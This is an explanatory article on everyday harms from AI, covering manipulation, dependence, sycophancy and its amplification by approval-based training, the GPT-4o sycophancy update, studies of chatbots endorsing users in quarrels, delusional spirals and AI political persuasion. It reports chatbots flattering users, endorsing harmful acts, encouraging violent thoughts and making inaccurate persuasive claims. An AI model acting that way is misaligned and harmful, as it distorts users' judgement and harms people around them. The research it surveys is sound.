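# Everyday harms from AI to ordinary people: manipulation, dependence and the loss of individual agency

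## What everyday harm from AI is, and how it differs from catastrophe

Everyday harm from AI is a loss that a person suffers through ordinary use of an AI system. Each instance is usually small, and the person often doesn't notice it. It can happen without anyone committing a crime, and even when the software works as its makers intended. Examples include flattery that spoils someone's judgement, hidden influence on opinions, hours lost to a screen, emotional dependence on a chatbot, skills that fade because a machine does the work, and personal decisions handed to AI without much thought. Much of the public argument about AI risk is instead about catastrophe, the chance that advanced AI could kill or permanently subjugate humanity. Everyday harms differ from catastrophe in almost every respect, including how people could find out whether they are happening.

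A woman might open a social media app in the morning to see whether her brother has posted pictures of his new baby. He has, but she keeps scrolling and puts the phone down thirty-five minutes later. If she would rather have spent that time on something else, the app may have harmed her by holding her attention. At work she writes an assessment of a junior colleague with an assistant that suggests how to finish her sentences. She accepts two phrases slightly less warm than the ones she had in mind. The finished assessment may express an opinion she did not hold before, and she may go on holding it. In the evening she describes a quarrel with her sister to a chatbot, which has only her side of the story. It replies that her anger is understandable and drafts a firm message, which she sends. The chatbot's reply may have impaired her judgement and hurt her sister, who never used the chatbot.

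It is also quite possible that she liked the pictures, the cooler phrase was fairer to the colleague, and the message to her sister was overdue, in which case nothing bad happened. An outside observer could not tell that day from a harmful one.

### The systems and who uses them

The chatbot in this story runs on a language model. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. It writes a new reply each time, based on the conversation so far, and can affect how a person interprets what she sees. A basic recommender feed affects what she sees by ranking existing posts or videos. It estimates how likely she is to click on each one, keep watching it or reply to it, and puts those with the highest scores at the top. An AI agent is a language model that can act on a user's behalf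 with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. It chooses a step, carries it out, reads the result and chooses the next, so the user may see only the final result, such as a completed booking.

Feeds on the large social networks reach billions of people. Chatbots had few users before late 2022 and now have at least hundreds of millions. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the world's largest companies, cites US Census Bureau figures showing that 42% of American firms with at least 250 staff were using AI in August 2026, up from 33% that January. The share among US businesses of all sizes was 22%. The study also found that 96 of the 100 largest companies worldwide build AI into their operations or into what they sell. A person can therefore be affected by an AI system without having chosen to use one.

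### Kinds of influence, and two ways they harm

These harms mostly threaten agency, which is a person's capacity to form her own beliefs, judge by her own values and act on those judgements. Outside influence does not by itself reduce agency, since people often change their minds for good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes several kinds of influence that people treat as one in ordinary speech. To illustrate each kind, suppose a gym member tells the gym's chatbot that she wants to cancel her membership.

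- **Rational persuasion** works through true and relevant reasons that the listener can examine. The chatbot points out that she has already paid for next month and that rejoining later carries a fee. She can check both facts and decide that they don't matter to her.
- **Manipulation** bypasses or weakens her ability to reason about the choice. She has mentioned feeling low about her weight, and the chatbot replies that people who give up at this point usually come to despise themselves for it.
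- **Deception** is the special case of manipulation that deliberately plants a false belief. The chatbot states that her contract runs until June, when it ended in March.
- **Coercion** forcibly removes options. The gym refuses to release her at all unless she pays for three more months.
- **Nudging** rearranges the choice and leaves every option open. The cancellation page opens with "pause my membership" already ticked, and one click unticks it.

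Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in their account of manipulation, but that word fits a salesman better than software. A feed that learned from click data to show anxious people alarming headlines may exploit their anxiety even though no engineer planned it and the program has no evident intention. The effect on a user's reasoning matters more to her than whether anyone intended it. The researchers themselves measure what the model writes and what people then do, and neither measurement requires a theory of machine intentions.

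They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone influences a person. On their account, manipulation always involves process harm because manipulating a person fails to respect her own deliberation. Outcome harm occurs when the influence changes her belief or behaviour in a way that is bad for her. Either kind can occur alone. A chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with invented statistics does process harm, even though the smoker may live longer as a result. If an honest adviser gives sound reasons for an investment that later collapses, the client suffers outcome harm, but the adviser has not wronged her.

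The distinction between process harm and outcome harm matters to regulators. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They counted how often the model used manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm. For outcome harm, they measured how much people's beliefs and actions changed compared with those of participants who read static information cards. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. The outcome measure also picks up honest persuasion, so it overstates what manipulation achieved. Still, a regulator who counts manipulative cues in transcripts will not learn how much damage they did. Looking mainly at serious damage, as European law does, will miss attempts that failed.

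Several everyday harms involve no manipulator. For example, a student who lets a chatbot write every essay can be treated courteously throughout and still never learn to write.

### Dependence that does no harm

Dependence isn't bad in itself either. A short-sighted person depends on her glasses all day and loses nothing by it, because her eyes would not have recovered with practice, the glasses do one thing she wants done, and any optician can replace them. A patient's dependence on a doctor is riskier, because she cannot check most of what the doctor tells her. She relies instead on the doctor's licence and duty to put her interests first, the threat of a lawsuit, and the possibility of a second opinion. People who use digital maps may well lose the habit of learning their way around a city. Most would knowingly accept that trade, though they might regret it if the battery died on a mountain.

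The examples suggest what to ask when someone relies on an AI system. Would she have developed the ability otherwise, and did she want it? Can she get by without the system, or switch to another? Does the company that provides it gain when she is better off, or only when she comes back? Does the reliance harm other parts of her life, such as her friendships? If a lonely man talks to a chatbot each evening and sees his friends more often because he is less miserable, his dependence is roughly like the optician example, but not if he has stopped answering his friends' calls. His hours of use can't distinguish these cases, which is a reason to be wary of figures that treat heavy use as harm.

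### Everyday harm beside extinction

Extinction scenarios usually end in an event, such as an engineered pandemic or a seizure of power by AI systems that have escaped human control, though the build-up may take years. Everyday harm mostly happens without such an event. An expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, wrote that "overreliance evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". This difference in speed has exceptions. Bad medical advice can injure someone in an afternoon, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step, would be a slow catastrophe.

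Harms that develop slowly are hard to see. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, and found that 41% of the companies acknowledged discrimination, 6% overreliance and 4% loss of human agency. For the largest 1,000 companies, they estimate 1.5% for overreliance and 0.4% for loss of agency. Only 2% of the top 100 acknowledged AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals, and none acknowledged a dangerous race between developers, so the figures don't establish that companies overlook everyday harms in particular. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. The figures do support the claim that companies rarely put everyday harms on record, even though nearly all of the largest ones deploy AI systems.

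For the person affected, a typical everyday harm, such as a lost half hour or a needlessly sharp message, is far less severe than death, but the worst cases can be much more serious. One expert on the same panel gave a 10% probability to severe harm from the loss of agency, citing suicides that people had linked to daily reliance on AI as a conversational partner or therapist. That figure is one person's judgement, not a measured rate.

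Extinction would affect everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. Everyday harm could reach every user, along with people such as the sister in the story, and it is serious because it affects so many people. As an illustration, if a billion people each lost ten minutes a day that they would rather have spent otherwise, they would together lose about 19,000 years of human time daily. Philosophers disagree about whether many trivial losses ever amount to a grave one. Akbulut and colleagues designed their experiments around the possibility that they do, treating slight harm to individuals as a possible sign of large harm to a society.

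Extinction is irreversible, but people may recover from lesser losses of agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes these losses with two quantities. H_agency(t) measures how much effective influence people have at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Q_agency is the probability, within a given failure scenario, that people keep meaningful agency or regain it, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q_agency. People could have little influence today and still be likely to regain it. The loss becomes an existential concern when the means of regaining influence are permanently gone. Most everyday harm is mild by this test, because a user can delete the app, ring her sister or practise writing. Harm is harder to reverse when the user never learned the skill, or when a school or hospital has rebuilt its routines around the system and one person's decision to stop using it has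 little effect.

Everyday harm also differs from catastrophe in the role of consent. No one agrees to extinction, but a chatbot's user chose to use it, may pay for it, and may recommend it to friends. Her approval matters because adults are entitled to trade skill for convenience or solitude for artificial company, and an outsider who overrules them needs good reasons. But her consent counts for less if she doesn't know what she is giving up, and even less if the system has shaped the preferences that lead her to approve of it, and she can't consent for anyone else.

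### How experts rank the loss of agency

The panel already mentioned produced the fullest comparison of AI risks so far. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts judged 24 risks, looking five years ahead. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI as well as systems that diminish human control. This loss may leave people feeling disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled". Emotional dependence fell under a separate entry, "overreliance and unsafe use".

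For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the panel expected the most severe harm from these five risks:

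| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Loss of human agency ranked below all of these. It also missed the top five when all the experts, regardless of field, chose up to three risks that worried them most; weapons and cyberattacks led that list with 26.8%. In a second scenario, with pragmatic and cost-effective safeguards, the panel still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% probability of catastrophe. Loss of agency was not among the five risks that stayed above 10%, so its probability was between 5% and 10%.

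These numbers are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The ranking, however, tends to understate some everyday harms. Its severity scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, but not lost skill, weakened judgement or damaged friendships. An expert who thought AI would leave millions of people less able to run their own lives could count that only under one of the listed areas, such as civil rights or financial loss. This probably helps explain why overreliance ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing things the scale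 does not fully capture, or that risks outside one's own field come to mind more easily.

Loss of agency ranks much higher in surveys that use different questions. It was the greatest worry in the expert essays that Elon University (2026) collected on human resilience in the face of AI. In Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, more than 300 experts expected mostly negative change by 2035 in nine of twelve human traits, including sense of agency. These results don't refute the Delphi ranking, since people asked about human capacities will naturally focus on them. But they do suggest that where everyday harm ranks depends heavily on what the ranking measures.

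### The satisfied victim and the missing comparison

These harms are hard to measure directly because the harmed person may be satisfied. If the chatbot's flattery has made the woman surer of herself and less fair to her sister, she will rate the conversation highly because of that flattery. Complaints and star ratings work well enough for detecting faulty appliances, but here they can make a harmful conversation look like a good one.

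The other problem is that there is no clear baseline for comparison. To know how the chatbot affected her, we would need to know how the evening would have gone without it, which depends on what would have taken its place. A wise friend might have talked her out of sending the message, but if she had been alone, she might have sent a crueller one. A member of the Delphi panel raised the same difficulty about a formula that estimates kidney function less accurately for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. Compared with an accurate blood test, the formula leads to deaths. But the blood test is expensive and these patients might never have received it, so it is no longer obvious what to compare the formula with. The comparison is even harder across a whole population, because people who avoid AI still work and argue with people who use it, and read what they write.

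Experiments partly solve this by randomly assigning people to use a system or not. But most can follow people only for a short time, and ethics boards will not let researchers inflict serious harm on purpose, so trials tend to capture small, short-term effects. Records of real use cover far more people over longer periods, but without a control group, researchers cannot separate a chatbot's effects from traits its users already had. For example, lonely people may seek out companion apps, in which case loneliness among users is little evidence that the apps cause it.

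A contented user may be unharmed, so a claim of hidden harm needs evidence other than her contentment, such as a test she takes without the system, the sister's account of the quarrel, or her own verdict after a month away from the app.

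## Flattery: how training for approval produces it and what it does to judgement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm its user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Sometimes it produces a plain error, as when a chatbot drops a correct answer because the user doubts it. Often it concerns a question whose answer can't be looked up, as when the chatbot took the woman's side against her sister. The tendency comes largely from training that rewards assistants for answers people like.

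### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Developers start by collecting comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people will pick. The preference model gives every answer a score, or reward. A widely used link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

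P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If we know how often raters picked A, we can rearrange the formula to find the gap in scores that fits their choices: r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem, and the model can either praise it or point out that the second verse is weak. If raters prefer the praise in 55% of pairs, the praise scores higher than the criticism by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which is a very small difference.

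The developer next trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. With nothing to hold it back, the assistant would drift towards whatever odd text the preference model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this standard method, whose full name is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant maximises its average reward minus w × KL, where KL measures how far its answer probabilities have moved from the old ones and w is the weight of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

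new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / w)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the original model praised such poems half the time, the odds rise from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the assistant now praises the poem about 88 times in 100 and criticises it the other 12.

The raters were split 55 to 45, but the assistant is split 88 to 12 because of the penalty weight. At a weight of 1, the assistant would have matched the raters' 55%, and at 0.05 it would have reached 98%. The lower the weight, the more training amplifies the raters' small majority.

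The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. A model that praised bad poems only once in 100 times would rise to about seven. Shapira and colleagues show that a model already confident of its answer hardly changes, so this kind of training probably adds more flattery about poems and quarrels than about capital cities. Training also makes a model more honest when raters prefer honesty. If 55% of them had chosen the criticism, the same training would have led the model to criticise bad poems 88 times in 100.

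A few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose people prefer the praise to each of nine possible criticisms by 55 to 45, but prefer a tenth, exceptionally helpful criticism to the praise by 95 to 5. Averaged over all ten pairings, the scores favour criticism, even though the praise wins nine of them. Under gentle training, this average determines whether the assistant shifts towards praise or criticism.

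Shapira and colleagues tested whether real preference models tend to reward flattery. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The corrections scored higher on most questions, which is evidence against the idea that training for approval inevitably produces flattery. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the top score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the error on questions where agreement had scored higher, and reduced it where correction had scored higher.

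Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and think the wrong answer is right. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. They have not tested this, but it is relevant to the thumbs-up buttons under chatbot replies, since the person clicking usually wrote the prompt.

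In principle, the developer can easily fix this by subtracting 0.2 from the score of the praise, which keeps the split even. The researchers prove that this type of penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the increase. In practice, the developer needs a program that can recognise undue agreement. Users often imply their views without stating them, and such a program will sometimes mistake a neutral reply for an endorsement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and two research groups, note that training now also often includes synthetic examples based on written principles, though human feedback remains central.

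### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, staff changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

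The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and because the changes were made together, the click-based reward may not be the only cause.

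Before the update was released, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

### How much current models flatter

Scores for newer models depend heavily on the test. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On one set of debatable questions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without special instructions and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement. Because the questions were open to debate, these results can't show that any particular agreement was wrong. Naveed and Fain also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that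 invite common misconceptions but have answers that can be checked. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the model was accurate 59.6% of the time by default, 81.9% when told to be accurate, and 8.7% when told to please.

Sycophancy appears less common in real conversations, at least by the developer's own count. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader and found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked the chatbot Claude what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user. In conversations about relationships,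 Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not credit the whole improvement to the new training, because much else had changed between the two models.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no clear trend towards more flattery in newer models. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies, in addition to the one in their main experiment.

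### What users approve of

People seem to approve of some conversations with Claude that could harm them. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment, in which people hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these were more likely to have a thumbs-up than the average conversation.

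The pattern changed in the few conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and regretting it. But they stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they did not know it was false. These comparisons are limited because few people rate their conversations, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply.

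Such approval would matter most if it fed back into training, so the researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering replies, such as a request for a verdict on a personal dilemma. For each prompt they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore favoured such replies less than the raw thumbs data would suggest, but it did not discourage them.

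In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one when asked which they would most like to keep talking to. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenger more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

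However, more flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned about 400 people to different versions of GPT-5.4-mini, half to discuss policy and half to get feedback on emails they had written. People rated the version with the accuracy instruction as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the versions told to flatter did no better than the ordinary one. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than a standard one. Companies may already supply about as much agreement as most users want. If so, they have little commercial reason to add more, but a company that made its assistant much franker would probably get lower ratings.

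### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

The most influential evidence on judgement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

One set of prompts held 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Another held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post used, readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply explained that parks don't provide bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up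 "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. Across the 2,000 posts, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The last set held 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

The main result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which probably means 49 percentage points. Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the ordinary requests, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that figure. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on the study, interprets the result the same way and reports that the most agreeable model reached 94%, 55 points above the human rate. On that reading, the average model endorsed the user about 88% of the time.

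The way Cheng and colleagues counted replies and chose posts makes these numbers less stark. They left out replies that took no clear side, which left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests for the median model. A chatbot that usually says "it depends" and otherwise agrees would therefore get a high score. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where readers had condemned the writer. Still, 51% is a lot of support for people whom those readers had judged to be in the wrong.

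The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In each, some participants received replies that endorsed their behaviour and others received replies that disapproved of it. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Experiment | What participants did | Feeling in the right, after endorsement compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair |
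|---|---|---|---|
| 2a (804 people) | Imagined being in a conflict and read a reply in a warm or a machine-like style | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| 2b (801 people) | Did the same, but believed the reply came from a person or from an AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| 3 (800 people) | Discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects are smallest in the live conversations, which come closest to ordinary use. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After disapproving replies, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after endorsing replies. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

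Knowing that the adviser was an AI did not protect participants. In experiment 2b, everyone read AI-written text, but some believed that a person had written it. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted it less and rated it lower, yet endorsement shifted their judgement of the conflict about as much. A cold, machine-like style made no difference to that judgement either. But endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

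People again preferred the endorsing replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality and saying they were 13% more likely to come back. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on what participants said they would do, since nobody tracked whether they returned.

### What the comparison shows

None of the participants in the three experiments received a neutral reply or thought the quarrel over alone. The results therefore show that people responded differently to endorsement and disapproval, but not which of the two caused the difference. If participants in the live chats would have rated their willingness to apologise at 5 without any reply, a gap of half a point could mean that flattering replies lowered it to 4.5 or that critical replies raised it to 5.5. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that participants often took neutral replies for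 approval.

A developer can use these results as they stand to choose between a flattering assistant and a frank one, but they don't show whether a person is better off describing a quarrel to a chatbot or not consulting one at all. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had judged that the person whose role participants took was in the wrong. But no one had heard the other side of the real quarrels, so some of the participants who came away feeling justified may well have been right.

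Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the experiments' human baseline in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, published in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences. But he argues that highly rated online comments may not resemble the way people talk to those they know, and that humans flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A less sycophantic AI might also seem colder and be harder to use.

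Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline can be right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect an AI to be neutral too, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They leave open whether close friends would respond more or less like the chatbots. Meng's point has some force, since the woman's best friend might well have taken her side. But a friend who knows the sister can draw on more than the woman's account, and has to live with the consequences of bad advice.

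Later experiments included the missing groups. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that laid out several perspectives and took no position. Among their 1,099 participants, those who had a single conversation about a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blame differs somewhat from unwillingness to apologise, but the result suggests that some of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the critical replies. In a separate three-week trial, sycophantic conversations had no measurable effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. People who had them reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than people who talked to the neutral chatbot, 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale.

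Conlon and Schwardmann added a comparison group who had no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a list of 30, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much of it to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. These discussions still moved opposing groups closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected them to push people further in the direction they already favoured. The effect was weaker when the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, but even then people did not end up further apart than those who had decided alone.

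This is probably because a flattering adviser can still be informative. A chatbot might tell someone who wants to put all her money into one share that her instinct is sound, but also explain diversification. On tasks with a correct answer, the standard chatbot made people slightly more accurate. But most of these decisions didn't involve wounded pride, and none required the chatbot to rely on one person's account of a quarrel. In a dispute between sisters, the chatbot may have little neutral information to offset its agreement. The evidence that flattery distorts judgement is therefore strongest for conflicts between people, and even there it mainly shows that a flattering chatbot is worse than a frank one.

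### When agreement escalates into delusion

In rare cases, a chatbot's agreement over many messages leads a user to believe something detached from reality, such as that they have made a historic discovery or are under surveillance. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis". Flattery can contribute to it even when everything the chatbot says is true, because the chatbot can select which facts to mention.

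Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He asks a chatbot about it, and it points out five real incidents, each of which would be twice as likely if there were a plot. If he takes them at face value, they multiply the odds by 32 and raise his estimate to 78%. But if the chatbot would have found five suspicious incidents in any office because he asked for them, they are not evidence of a plot, and his estimate should stay at 10%. He calculated correctly but treated selected evidence as a fair sample.

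In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of conversations with a sycophantic chatbot. Their simulated user updates beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability and still becomes dangerously confident in false ideas. The effect persists when the chatbot can't invent facts, and also when the user knows that it may be sycophantic. The model shows that this can happen to a rational person, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

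A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a task in which people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Someone who suspects the numbers must rise by two, and sees only examples that do, will grow more confident in a rule that may be too narrow. Over three rounds with an ordinary GPT model, participants' confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. Random sequences that obeyed the true rule helped people more, because some contradicted their expectations.

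*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of the severe cases. The researchers analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy, and in about a fifth the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to run much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

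These logs cannot show how common such spirals are. Many of the participants came from a support group for people with this experience, and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. They had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so nobody can say whether 80% is unusual. The logs also cannot show what started the spirals, because a person who is becoming delusional may seek out a chatbot that never objects.

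Extreme cases are rare among ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations. Where the potential was at least moderate, it usually grew over the conversation as the user asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had adopted elaborate false beliefs and acted on them, and some had lost money or relationships as a result. Most of these people expressed no regret and continued to hold the beliefs.

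## Persuasion and manipulation in conversation

A flattering chatbot mostly confirms what its user already thinks. But a chatbot can also argue someone out of a view, and a company, a campaign or a government can instruct it to do so. Experiments show that this works, at least for a while. It is harder to tell whether it harms anyone, because a changed survey answer doesn't show why the person changed it.

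### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A participant rates from 0 to 100 how far she agrees with a statement, such as that the government should allow more homes on farmland. She then chats with a language model that the researchers have told to argue for the statement, and afterwards she rates it again. Other participants, assigned at random, either have no conversation or chat about something unrelated. The comparison group is necessary because answers change even without persuasion, as participants may have clicked carelessly the first time or had longer to think.

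Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. The group that discussed farmland ends at 57 and the comparison group at 47, so the conversation had an effect of 57 − 47 = 10 points. It may have moved everyone by 10 points, or moved a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all, so a 10-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

### Why more claims persuade more people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The conversations took nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message written by the same model moved it by 6.1.

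Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computation in training adding an estimated 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This works much like a preference model, but selects for changed opinions instead of approval. The method added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it, and made a small one at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points to commercial models. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a strong persuader without a large developer's permission.

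Models told to offer plenty of facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models did worse than those told only to be persuasive when they were instructed to recast arguments in terms of the listener's moral values or to draw out the listener's personal experiences, two techniques that political scientists have used with human persuaders. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

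The evidence that the models used to persuade people was not always sound. Over the whole study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Such a system would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

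The false claims don't seem to explain why the models are persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more convincing. David Rand, a co-author, likewise says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth. The models probably make false claims because they are told to produce dozens of facts and run short of good ones.

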